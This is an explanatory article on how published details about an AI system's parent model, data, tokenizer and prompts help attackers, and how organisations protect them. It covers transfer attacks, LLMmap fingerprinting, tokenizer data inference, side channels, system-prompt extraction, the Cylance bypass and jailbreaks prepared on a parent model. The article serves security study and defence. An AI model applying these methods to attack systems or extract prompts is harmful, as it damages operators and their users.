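# How information about an AI system's design, training data and related models helps attackers, and how organisations protect it

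## Which information counts as an asset, and what an attacker can know

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. An attacker may want to fool a system, copy it, corrupt it, or find out whose records its developers trained it on, and knowing how they built it helps with all of these. Much of that knowledge is available outside the system, in documentation, datasets and other models with the same origin. Organisations guard some of this material like trade secrets. They publish much of the rest, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes because nobody thought it was sensitive.

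Suppose a motor insurer wants software to sort incoming claims into those to pay at once, those to send to a claims handler and those to send to the fraud team. Its engineers download an open-weight language model (one whose developer makes the complete file public), train it further on past claims and connect it to the insurer's website. In a post on the company's engineering blog, they name the model they started from and the main dataset they used, a public collection of anonymised accident claims. They don't mention that they also used six years of the insurer's own closed claim files.

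A model like this is a very large formula. The numbers inside it are its parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them until the formula gives the right answers on a set of examples. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, write this as F(ω, X) ≈ Y, where F is the model, ω its weights, X the example inputs and Y the correct answers. For the insurer, X is a set of old claims and Y is the pile each one belonged in. If training went well, F can also sort claims that were not in that set. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The open-weight model the engineers downloaded is the parent model, and the version that now sorts claims is the deployed model. Querying a model means sending it an input and looking at the output, as a customer does, in effect,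 by filing a claim online and receiving the money within the hour.

Several people might want to attack that deployed model. A fraudster wants wording that sends a false claim to the pay-at-once pile. If he works out the wording on a similar model at home (a surrogate model) and then submits it to the insurer, he has carried out a transfer attack. A competitor may want to copy the model without paying to develop it (model extraction). Somebody else may want to know whether a particular person's claim was in the training data (membership inference). A fraudster could also plant doctored records in a dataset that the insurer will train on next year (data poisoning).

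### Three groups of assets

In security work, an asset is anything whose theft, exposure or alteration would harm the organisation. The obvious one in an AI system is the file holding the deployed model's parameters. *General controls*, part of the open guide to AI security maintained by the software-security foundation OWASP, lists twelve assets. The list begins with training, validation and test data, followed by the model and its hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training starts). It then includes "documentation of models and the process of their development including experiments", which is ranked no lower. The remaining entries are the model's input and output, material the system automatically inserts into the input, the behaviour the developers intended, and any data or models from outside.

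OWASP therefore lists documentation as an asset alongside what it describes, and gives the example of teaching engineers not to leave their documentation lying around. It also suggests decoys to draw out intruders, including a document that seems to have been exposed by accident and leads to a trap. That decoy would make little sense unless attackers went looking for documents.

Twelve entries are a lot to carry around, and for the purpose of asking what helps an attacker they fall into three groups.

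A **system specification** is any record of how developers built a system: its architecture (the arrangement of the formula), its settings, the preprocessing that turns a raw claim into model input, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text), the components and the test results. Examples include the insurer's blog post, the internal page that explains how the software shortens long claims, and the spreadsheet of claims that the model got wrong in testing. Specifications differ greatly in how much they reveal, and a fraudster might prefer the spreadsheet to the blog post. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors learn less from a high-level summary, such as a "model card", than from full documentation of training and testing. The same is presumably true of an attacker with the same documents.

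**Related datasets.** These are the data the developers used and any data that resembles it. An attacker often doesn't need the originals. Grosse and colleagues note that some images of the right sort can be enough to attack an image classifier, even if the victim didn't train on them. For a spam filter, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) mentions two ways to get substitute data: intercepting network traffic while the filter runs, or collecting legitimate and spam emails from another source. The insurer can restrict access to its own closed files, but with a public collection of accident claims, it could only have kept secret the fact that it used them.

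The models related to the insurer's deployed model include its parent, sibling models that the insurer or unknown firms made from the same parent, earlier versions, and experiments that the engineers discarded. A trial model that missed its accuracy target still started from the same parent and learned from the same claims, and it may be on a shared drive that nobody has looked at since. OWASP notes that an attacker who obtains model parameters can use them to prepare attacks on a model's inputs. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes two routes of this kind. In one, an attacker explores a poorly secured research environment, learns the architecture, builds a surrogate model and uses it to develop attacks on the production version. In the other, a firm puts the same model into several products, and an attacker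 who obtains one instance prepares an attack that works on all of them.

### Four things an attacker can know

Saying that an attacker "knows about" a system is too vague to reason with. The computer scientist Battista Biggio and his colleagues broke the idea into parts over a series of papers, starting from the components that anyone has to put together when designing a classifier. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, which is a statement of the scheme from 2014, already has the four parts, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, give them in a compact form:

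- the training data, D;
- the input features, X, meaning the properties of a real object that the model receives as numbers (for the insurer, the words of the claim and fields such as the repair cost);
- the learning algorithm, f, together with the quantity that training tries to minimise; knowing f can mean knowing that the model is a neural network of a given architecture;
- the parameters, w, with the hyperparameters.

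An attacker's knowledge is then θ = (D, X, f, w). A hat over a letter marks an approximation, so D̂ is data that the attacker collected as a substitute for D.

An attacker with open-box access knows everything about the system. Most of the literature calls this white-box access, and the NCSC calls it a "transparent box". Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do, as Biggio and Roli explain. A defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge should also work against weaker ones.

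In the typical grey-box case, the attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the parameters. He collects similar data, perhaps labels it with the target's own answers, and trains a surrogate on it. His knowledge is (D̂, X, f, ŵ). If he doesn't know the algorithm either, he has to guess it, and his knowledge becomes (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The terminology varies a little. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) uses "surrogate learners" for the case where the attacker has the training data, because it is public, and lacks only the algorithm. That case is relevant to an insurer that trained on a public collection.

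Closed-box access (also called black-box or "opaque box") is the most limited kind, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli object to describing this attacker as having no knowledge at all, as some papers do, and their objection seems right. Anyone attacking a malware detector must have some idea which kind of features it uses, because adding code that never runs will not affect a detector that watches what a program does when it runs. Likewise, anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli therefore write the closed-box case as (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), with a hat on every letter and no letter missing. The insurer's fraudster starts with this kind of access, and even before reading the engineering blog he knows that the model takes motor claims as input and was trained on motor claims.

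Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, use the same three bands and define the middle one broadly. Their grey-box attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data, or may simply have data drawn from the same distribution. The terms need care, because in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, "white-box" means access to the weights and internal workings and the ability to fine-tune the model, while documents, code and training data count as "outside-the-box" access. Someone can have extensive outside-the-box access without any white-box access. This distinction helps show what publication gives away, because a blog post can change what people know about a model without changing what they can do to it.

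### What the blog post changes

Here is the fraudster's position before and after he reads the insurer's post.

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, D | Motor claims of some sort | The public collection, free to download. The insurer's own files are still missing |
| Input features, X | Guesses from the online claim form | The parent's way of splitting text into units, which comes with the download. Any extra fields are still a guess |
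| Learning algorithm, f | Probably a neural network | The parent's architecture, and the fact that the engineers fine-tuned it. Their exact settings are still missing |
| Parameters, w | Only what the model's answers reveal | The parent's parameters, from which the deployed ones started |

The fraudster has moved from the closed-box end of the scale well into the grey-box range, although nobody broke in and his access hasn't changed. He can still only file claims and see what happens.

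The last row of the table fits the four-item scheme least well. Biggio and Roli's grey-box attacker has to estimate the parameters by training a surrogate on whatever data he can find. An attacker who knows which open-weight model the target was fine-tuned from can skip much of that work. Let w₀ be the parent model's parameters and Δ the changes made by fine-tuning, so that the deployed model has parameters w = w₀ + Δ. The fraudster now has w₀ exactly and lacks only Δ. How much this helps him depends on how far fine-tuning moved the model in the respects that matter to him, which the equation doesn't show.

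Smaller disclosures also bring an attacker closer to the transparent box. In the NCSC's example, a website resizes every uploaded image to the dimensions the model requires. A visitor who notices the resizing learns the shape of the model's input, which is a fact about X.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry and asked whether outsiders could access their training data, their models and the inputs to them. Respondents generally reported that outsiders either could query the model and see its outputs or had no access at all. Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic work is often "too generous" to the attacker, for instance in how much of the training data it assumes he can alter or how many queries it assumes he can send. This is a good reason to doubt a paper that assumes, without justification, that the attacker has three of the four letters. But the survey's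 access questions didn't cover what outsiders could learn from public sources, and an attacker can learn a dataset's name from a blog without any access to the data or the model. If attackers usually start with only query access, public information is one of the few easy ways to improve on it.

The gain also depends on the attacker's goal. Poisoning requires knowledge of the training data and some way to change it, so the dataset's name is the most useful detail in the post for a poisoner. Someone using a surrogate model to prepare a deceptive claim will probably care more about the parent model. A thief who already has the parameter file has no reason to attempt model extraction.

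### A claim and two questions

In 2022 the NCSC wrote that if a developer's open-source parent model is publicly known, as it is after a post like the insurer's, "you are helping an attacker with a transfer attack". The attacker can make a surrogate from the same parent, and it will share many properties with the deployed model because both inherited them. An attack prepared on the surrogate exploits such properties, so it is more likely to work on the deployed model too. The NCSC added that models made by transfer learning (reusing what a pretrained model has already learned, as fine-tuning does) are particularly vulnerable for this reason, but it did not advise against the practice, which saves money and training time and reduces carbon emissions.

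The later edition, the NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, says more cautiously that developers who disclose the parent model "may" make themselves more vulnerable. It also extends the warning to services that run on a variant of a known open-source language model, which would cover the insurer. Both editions describe a plausible mechanism but offer no measurement of its effect. The mechanism would be a poor guide to the insurer's decision if attacks prepared on an unrelated model worked almost as well, or if fine-tuning on insurance claims had changed the model enough to make attacks prepared on the parent ineffective.

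How much a piece of information helps an attacker should be judged against what the same attacker could manage without it. In an invented example, if 30 in 100 false claims get through when the fraudster guesses the parent model and 32 when he knows it, the engineers gave away very little by naming it. If the figures are 5 and 60, they gave away a lot. Information can also help an attacker without raising the success rate. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh costs against benefits, so a fact that only saves a fraudster three weeks of trial and error could make an attack worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be.

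An attacker might learn the parent model's name even if the insurer keeps it secret. The NCSC concedes that the details of many models in use may already be public, because much of the industry grew out of academic research, where people share their work. The name might also be in a licence notice or a conference talk, or a patient outsider might work it out from the model's answers. If that takes an afternoon, secrecy would delay the attacker by only a few hours.

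## How outsiders find out what a system is built from

If the insurer deleted its blog post, the name of the parent model could probably still be found elsewhere. Job adverts list the tools a new employee should know, and the software sends technical details to everyone who uses it. The US non-profit MITRE classes the search for such material as reconnaissance in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which has separate entries for journal papers, preprints and company blogs. According to the entry on blogs, they often give more practical detail than papers, such as which frameworks a firm uses and how people access its model.

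### What organisations publish

The last column of this table shows which of the attacker's four items each source usually helps with: training data (D), input features (X), learning algorithm (f) or parameters (w).

| Source | What it typically gives away | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers and preprints | Architecture, training method, names of public datasets, and cases where the model fails | D, f |
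| Model cards and data cards (short standard descriptions of a model or dataset) | The parent model, test scores, the broad make-up of the training data | D, f, w |
| Patents | Preprocessing and features, often in several variants | X, f |
| Talks | A diagram of the whole system, and unrehearsed answers to questions | X, f |
| Job adverts | Frameworks, hardware, and the project the new person will join | f |
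| Licence notices | Names of outside models, datasets and code libraries | D, w |
| Code repositories | Preprocessing code, settings files, names of internal datasets | D, X, f |
| Error messages | Library versions, the maximum input length, sometimes a model's name | X, f |
| API metadata (technical fields sent along with each request or answer) | Model identifiers and counts of the text units processed | X, w |

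To get a patent, a firm has to describe its invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, so a patent can explain preprocessing in much more detail than a marketing page would. Jones Day's *Cylance builds leading patent portfolio directed to cybersecurity technologies using AI* (2023), a notice from the law firm that handles the filings, counts over 150 issued patents for Cylance, a maker of antivirus software. But applicants also claim variants they never build, so a reader can't tell from the patent alone which variant went into the product.

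A single source often doesn't reveal which model a system is built from, but two together may. Suppose a recruiter for the insurer posts a job advert asking for experience with a named family of open-weight models, and an engineer writes an error message for the claims page that gives the maximum length of a claim in tokens (the units into which a language model splits text). Each detail looks harmless on its own, but if only one model in the family has that limit, the fraudster can combine them to identify the parent model.

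### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

API metadata is easy to overlook because software generates it without anyone writing or approving it. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. A developer who posts as Fynn identified that model within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed the tool's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays and displays traffic between two others, and found that the outgoing request contained an identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast".

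Kimi K2.5, the parent named in that string, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The string also included the method of further training, since "RL" usually stands for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. "0317" looks like a date.

Cursor's vice-president of developer education, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection the same day, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) had reported the confirmation by 21 March. Moonshot said that Cursor had licensed access through a hosting company. The licence for Kimi K2.5 requires commercial products above a certain size to display the model's name prominently, so Cursor may never have been entitled to keep the name secret. VentureBeat raised the possibility that Cursor hadn't met the licence's terms at launch.

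eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) cites Robinson as saying that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the parent and the rest from Cursor's own training. In the notation used for the insurer, Cursor's training produced Δ, the difference between the parent and the deployed model. Δ isn't necessarily large, because the amount of computing is a poor measure of how far training moved the parameters.

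The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception. Cursor quickly restored the block, but the lapse in one release had already let outsiders learn the name. The name remained useful because the next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes.

### Identifying a model from its answers

If Cursor had renamed the identifier, an outsider could still have studied the model's replies. Simply asking a model what it is works badly. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that only a small subset of models correctly gave their own name or maker, and most of those gave the family but not the version. Others gave a wrong name or maker. A model from the company Upstage gave its name as GPT-3, and one from Qwen gave its maker as DeepMind. Developers often train models on the output of other companies' models,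 and a model can pick up a false identity from that output. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

LLMmap identifies a model from its answers. It is named after Nmap, a program that network testers use to identify a remote computer's operating system from its responses to unusual messages.

The designers began by choosing queries. A good query has to separate models from each other while giving steady results for any one model, whatever application surrounds it. Write M(q) for a model's answer to query q, s for everything the application adds (the system prompt, the degree of randomness, any framework around the model), and d for the distance between two answers. The average of these distances should then be

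- large for d(M(q), M′(q)), where M and M′ are different models;
- small for d(s(M(q)), s′(M(q))), where the model is the same and s and s′ are different applications.

Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate queries. Some were questions about the model's training, some were requests that a well-behaved model refuses, and others mixed languages. Refusals helped identify the model because their wording differs between models and hardly changes when a system prompt about banking or fitness is added. The team then used a greedy search to choose eight queries, adding the one that raised accuracy most at each step.

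Next, the attacker sends the eight queries to the target application and saves the answers. An ordinary chat window is enough for this.

In the last step, an existing text model converts each query and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network with about 8 million parameters combines the eight results to identify the model. One version of LLMmap picks from a fixed list of 42 model versions. The other produces a signature and finds the nearest one in a database, so users can add a newly released model by storing its signature, without retraining.

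Pasquini and colleagues ran the test on applications they simulated locally, not on other people's products. The simulations used 60 system prompts and a range of randomness settings, and about a fifth also used a framework that adds retrieved documents or asks the model to reason in steps. The system prompts used for training were different from those used for testing. The fixed-list version identified the right model 95.3% of the time on average with eight queries and about 90% with three. Using more than eight queries brought no further gain.

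The database version, which is closer to how a real attacker would work, scored 91% on models used in its training. It scored 81% on models left out of training and added to the database afterwards, and about 82% on ten further models that were not used to design the queries.

These figures depend on a short list of candidates, and public repositories hold a great many fine-tuned variants. Even in this test, LLMmap had difficulty telling closely related models apart. Its lowest score, about 85%, was for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with another company's fine-tuned version of that model. This mistake wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wants to identify the parent model.

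Fine-tuning can also make a model respond less like the model it was built from. In a small experiment, Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. A version trained to stop refusing harmful requests stayed closest, because it answered nearly everything else as before. A medical version changed most, wording its refusals differently and introducing itself as an OpenAI product. They conclude that a heavily fine-tuned model behaves like one that is new to the tool.

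The insurer happens to have a better defence. Its model sorts claims into three piles, so a fraudster who files a claim sees only a payment, a call from a claims handler or an investigation. LLMmap can't work from these because it needs sentences written by the model. If the insurer later let the same model write the letters that explain its decisions, outsiders would have those sentences.

### Fingerprinting without asking questions

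Passive fingerprinting identifies a model from its answers to questions the observer didn't choose. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, trained a text classifier to recognise models from their answers to ordinary prompts. It was right 70.8% of the time from one answer and 79.5% from eight. In the same test, LLMmap scored 74.8% with eight queries, and a weighted average of the two methods scored 85.7%. An automated method that asks the model its name scored 31.6%.

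Bhardwaj and Mishra's result was about 20 percentage points below the 95% that LLMmap's designers had measured. They wrote new system prompts and used a different set of models, and either change could explain the drop. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what an attacker should expect against an unfamiliar application.

Real products add difficulties that neither test covers well. One application may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so that eight answers come from two models. Another may have a second model edit the first one's output, which removes the first model's characteristic phrasing. Operators also replace models often, so a correct identification can be out of date within weeks.

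The models in LLMmap's tests all date from 2024 or earlier, and firms have since replaced most of them. The method should still work on newer models, because it only requires that models answer differently and that someone keeps the database current. The reported percentages may not hold, particularly if developers keep training their models on each other's output and the answers grow more alike.

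### Can an operator hide the fingerprint?

Pasquini and colleagues tried to defeat LLMmap, their own tool for identifying a model from its answers. They scanned the answers for the model's name, its maker's name and stock refusal phrases, and replaced any answer that matched with either a fixed sentence or an answer from another model chosen at random. Both methods cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and the other model's answers worked better because they misled the classifier.

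Acting as attackers again, they then dropped the kinds of query that the filter caught, and accuracy returned to about its earlier level. In another test they used 30 everyday requests, drawn at random from a public collection, and still identified the model about 90% of the time. No filter can pick out those requests, because honest customers send the same ones.

The defence also damages the product. A filter that rewrites every refusal interferes with behaviour the operator wants, and one that answered more kinds of query with somebody else's model would give customers less of the model they paid for. Pasquini and colleagues think there is unlikely to be a practical way to hide the fingerprint while keeping the model useful. That seems right for chatbots, but less obviously so for a system like the insurer's, where the operator can limit the output to one of three outcomes.

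### What tokenizers and hardware reveal

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers often publish it even when they keep the model private. The most common method for making one, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into one unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order, and that order reveals information about the sample.

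Hayase and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked backwards from that list. Suppose the sample mixes several categories, such as English, French and computer code, and let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i. Let cᵢ(p) be how often the pair p occurs in category i at a given step, which an outsider can estimate from any similar text. If the algorithm merged pair m at that step, m must have been the most frequent pair overall, so

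Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every other pair p.

Each merge adds more inequalities of this kind, and a standard optimisation method finds the shares that violate them least. Hayase and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the sample used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the sample used for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English.

This method gives only proportions, and only for categories the outsider thought to include. It also describes the sample that the developers used for the tokenizer, which may differ from the data they used for the model. The insurer's tokenizer came with the download, so the fraudster could use the method to learn about the parent model's origins, but not about the six years of closed claim files. He could learn more from a simpler method, comparing token counts. If a service reports how many tokens it counted in each message, he can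 run the same messages through public tokenizers and see which one gives the same counts. This shortens the list of possible parents, although several models may share a tokenizer.

Hardware can reveal a model's architecture through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing, power use or radio emissions. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, whose sizes depend on the sizes of the layers. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020), in *Cache Telepathy*, ran a spying program on the same processor as the target. By timing its own use of shared memory, the program detected when the target called the multiplication routine and how often. For one well-known image classifier, this narrowed an enormous number of possible designs to 16. Batina and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, held an electromagnetic probe near a small chip and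 recovered the number of layers and the number of units in each.

Both attacks require the attacker to be on the same machine as the target or close enough to use a probe. That is realistic for a camera or car the attacker can buy, but much harder for a model in a guarded data centre. An attacker who already knows which downloadable model the target was fine-tuned from gains little from either attack, because a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's architecture, which the attacker can read in the downloaded files.

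### System prompts

A system prompt reaches the model as text, in the same stream as the user's messages. Developers train models to give it priority and, if instructed, to keep it confidential, but this training only makes disclosure less likely and doesn't rule it out. Users have repeatedly got deployed models to repeat, summarise or translate their system prompts. An operator can block answers that copy the prompt word for word, but such a filter misses paraphrases. Attackers can't be sure that the text they extract is real, since a model may invent a plausible prompt. If the same text comes back in several separate conversations, it is more likely to be real.

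Many leaked system prompts reveal little beyond instructions on tone and manners, but others name internal tools or state rules. A rule can be more useful to an attacker than the name of the parent model. If the insurer's prompt included a rule that every claim above £3,000 must go to a claims handler, the fraudster would claim £2,900. He could also find that limit without seeing the prompt, by filing claims of different sizes, although each false claim would take time and carry some risk. OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks in language-model applications advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. The insurer should enforce such a limit in ordinary software, outside the model.

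### The Cylance bypass

Outsiders can directly inspect software that runs on the customer's own computer. The antivirus product CylancePROTECT shipped with a neural network that classified program files as malicious or harmless. In July 2019 the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to make the product accept most malicious files.

PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a copy of MITRE's case study, lists reconnaissance from public material as the first step of the attack. In the researchers' own account, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), this material comes later and plays a smaller part. The researchers mention patents and public talks only after they have turned on detailed logging and begun to take the code apart. One of these sources described the engine as an "ensemble", a group of models that work together, and the researchers found a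 component in the code called EnsembleReader, which loads the model.

The researchers learned nearly everything else from the product. Its log recorded an exact score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852. The researchers also found the encrypted model, its key, and a scoring function that they could call from a small program they wrote. This let them test files as often as they liked without Cylance noticing.

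The researchers then followed a file through the software. The engine turned the file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on whether it contained particular strings of text. Adding text to a program is easy and doesn't stop it working. But Cylance had stored the strings as hashes, codes that can't simply be turned back into text, so the researchers couldn't see which strings counted in a file's favour.

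Skylight Cyber found a clue in a list of a few dozen program families, which Cylance called centroids and used to override its neural network's mistakes. The entries had readable names, and one was a popular online game. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had retrained the model after adding the game, and that the model had learned to treat the game's text as a sign that a program was safe. The researchers bought the game, extracted the text from its main program and attached it to the end of Mimikatz. Mimikatz's score went from −852 to 999.

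The same trick worked on all ten programs in a list of the most common malware for May 2019. SecurityWeek reported that it also worked on over 83% of the 384 malicious files in a wider test. When the researchers attached the text several times, 88.54% passed as harmless.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that this was not a universal bypass, because it defeated one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances" and the product had others. Skylight Cyber had already run altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing else stopped them. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from a US vulnerability-reporting centre, gives two success rates for the bypass, about 85% from the researchers and 50% from Cylance's internal tests. Even at 50%, an attacker needs only a couple of attempts, and the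 advisory describes the effort as low at either rate.

BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the part of the software that reads files, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It issued a patch within days. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) describes how the company later asked an outside laboratory, SE Labs, to test the result. In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the trick still worked on the home edition, but said it could not check the business edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular strings, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for similar tricks.

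The case is weaker evidence that publication helps attackers than its place in a catalogue of reconnaissance might suggest. Without the patents and talks, the researchers would still have had the log, the model, the key and the scoring function. Shipping those to every customer did far more harm than describing the engine as an ensemble. The public source that helped most was the game, which Cylance had not published. BlackBerry's *Cylance Engine*, a public manual for a later product in the line, mentions file scoring and a way to download centroids.

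### Which secrets last

The parent model's name is hard to keep secret. The parent's developer may require credit, a hosting company may see the name, and the model's answers may resemble the parent's. Once leaked, the name stays accurate for a long time, because changing the parent means repeating the fine-tuning and all the tests. An organisation that hides the name should expect only to delay its discovery, perhaps by months if it is careful and by hours if one identifier leaks. Anyone who learns the name can usually learn the architecture too. A firm that trains its own model from scratch and runs it only on its own servers can keep the architecture secret for longer, though outsiders will still get hints from response times and token counts.

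System prompts leak easily, but an operator can rewrite one in an afternoon, and a leaked prompt loses value once its rules change. Anything inside software on a customer's machine should count as public from the day of release. Encryption didn't protect Cylance's model, because the product needed the key to work.

Facts are most likely to stay secret when no outsider needs them and no single answer reveals them. For the insurer, these include the contents of its closed claim files, the exact fine-tuning settings, the discarded trial models, and the spreadsheet of claims that the model got wrong. Fingerprinting and tokenizer analysis recover none of these, although other attacks can test whether a particular claim was in the files. A fraudster would most want the spreadsheet, which the insurer could protect with an ordinary access list.

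## Attacks prepared on a similar model

A fraudster who knows which model an insurer's system was built from can download that model and test false claims on it without anyone seeing the failed attempts. He might try four hundred versions of a claim and file only the most promising one. This transfer attack works only if wording that misleads his copy also misleads the insurer's model.

### Why one model's mistakes carry over

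A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is for a given input. Training lowers the loss across many examples. An attacker who wants to raise it for a single input can use the model's parameters, if they have them, to calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input increases. Together, these rates give the direction in which to change the input so that the loss rises fastest.

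Let g be the gradient of the deployed model's loss, ‖g‖ its length, and ε the size of the change that the attacker makes to the input. With full access he moves the input in the direction of g, and for a small change the loss rises by about ε‖g‖. An attacker who has only a surrogate must use the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, showed that the deployed model's loss then rises by about

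ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g and ĝ. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attacker's change makes the deployed model more accurate.

In an invented example, the attacker makes a change of size ε = 0.5, and the target model's gradient has length 4. With full access to the model, the attacker can raise its loss by 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. Using a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the target's raises the loss by 1.2, while using one with a cosine of 0.1 raises it by only 0.2. If the model gets the answer wrong once its loss has risen by 1.0, the attack works with the first surrogate but not the second. To succeed with the second, the attacker would need ε = 2.5, a change five times as large and much easier to notice.

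In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so a cosine of 0.6 would be remarkable if the two models had nothing in common. But models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on the same features of the input, so the same changes to the input tend to cause errors in both. A shared parent is another reason to expect alignment. The deployed model has parameters w₀ + Δ, and if Δ is small, a gradient calculated with the parent's w₀ should point in nearly the same direction. Experiments are needed to determine how small Δ must be.

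Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on several kinds of classifier, from simple linear ones to neural networks. For one task, telling handwritten eights from nines, they trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, and never queried the target. The better a surrogate's gradient lined up with the target's, the closer its attacks came to doing as much damage as attacks made with full access. Simple surrogates did about as well when trained on only a fifth of their images. The main results also held in a test on Android apps, where the attacker could only add features to a malicious app, to avoid breaking it, and could add at most 30 of a possible 5,000.

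The formula also implies that a target with a larger gradient is easier to fool, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Developers can reduce the gradient by training a smoother model, usually with a penalty on large parameters.

The best surrogate for preparing an attack isn't always the one that most resembles the deployed model. Demontis and colleagues found that simple, smooth surrogates usually gave better attacks. They also found that a complicated surrogate can have an irregular loss, with weak spots that disappear when it is retrained on a different sample of the same data. An attack that exploits such a spot is unlikely to work on other models.

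All this assumes inputs that can change by small amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel. Words can't change this way, so attackers on language models have to swap whole words or tokens and test the results, sometimes using the gradient as a guide. For text, the formula still gives a reason to expect similar models to share weaknesses, but it can't predict a success rate.

### From substitute models to known parents

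Early transfer attacks assumed an attacker who knew almost nothing about the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to build a "substitute" (a surrogate) by sending the target carefully chosen inputs and training the substitute on the target's outputs. The two didn't have to be the same kind of model. Neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear method, could each stand in for every kind of classifier in the study except decision trees. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports that, with a substitute trained on 800 queries, such attacks succeeded 96.19% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

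Those results suggest that an attacker who can send many queries may not need any documents. But the fraudster targeting the insurer couldn't send 800 queries without being arrested, because each one is a false claim in his own name.

An attacker who knows which model a target was built from can use that knowledge instead of querying the target repeatedly. *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep* (2018), a conference poster, describes an attack on a face-recognition model built from a public model called VGG-Face. The researchers trained the target themselves, and it recognised 65 celebrities with 98.55% accuracy. Their attack did not need full access to the target. It also avoided repeated queries, which might make the operator suspicious, according to the poster.

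In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) found ways to identify the parent model (the "Teacher") from which another model (the "Student") had been fine-tuned. They then used the Teacher to mislead image-recognition Students to which they had only closed-box access. They also proposed a defence that changes the Student enough to resist the attack and obscure its origin.

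These image models were relatively easy to attack because developers, to save money, often keep most of the parent's layers unchanged and train only a few new layers at the end. The attacker then has an exact copy of nearly the whole target. If he alters a photograph so that the copied layers produce a wrong description of it, the new layers receive that description, however well they were trained. *Headless Horseman* (2020) reports an attack that used only these shared layers, with no knowledge of the categories the target sorted images into. It cut the accuracy of one image classifier by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* also describes an attack that requires only the public parent.

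Developers who fine-tune a language model may adjust every layer, in which case the attacker's copy is no longer exact. The image results therefore do not show how well an attack would still work after ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

### Prompts prepared on a language model's parent

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. They took eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and Baichuan families, and fine-tuned each separately on five public datasets, which gave 40 targets. Two of the datasets contained general instructions, two coding tasks and one school mathematics.

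The attacker in these tests knew the parent model and had its parameters, but did not have the fine-tuning data or settings. The attacker also had no access to the target while preparing the attack, not even to query it. Most real attackers are less restricted.

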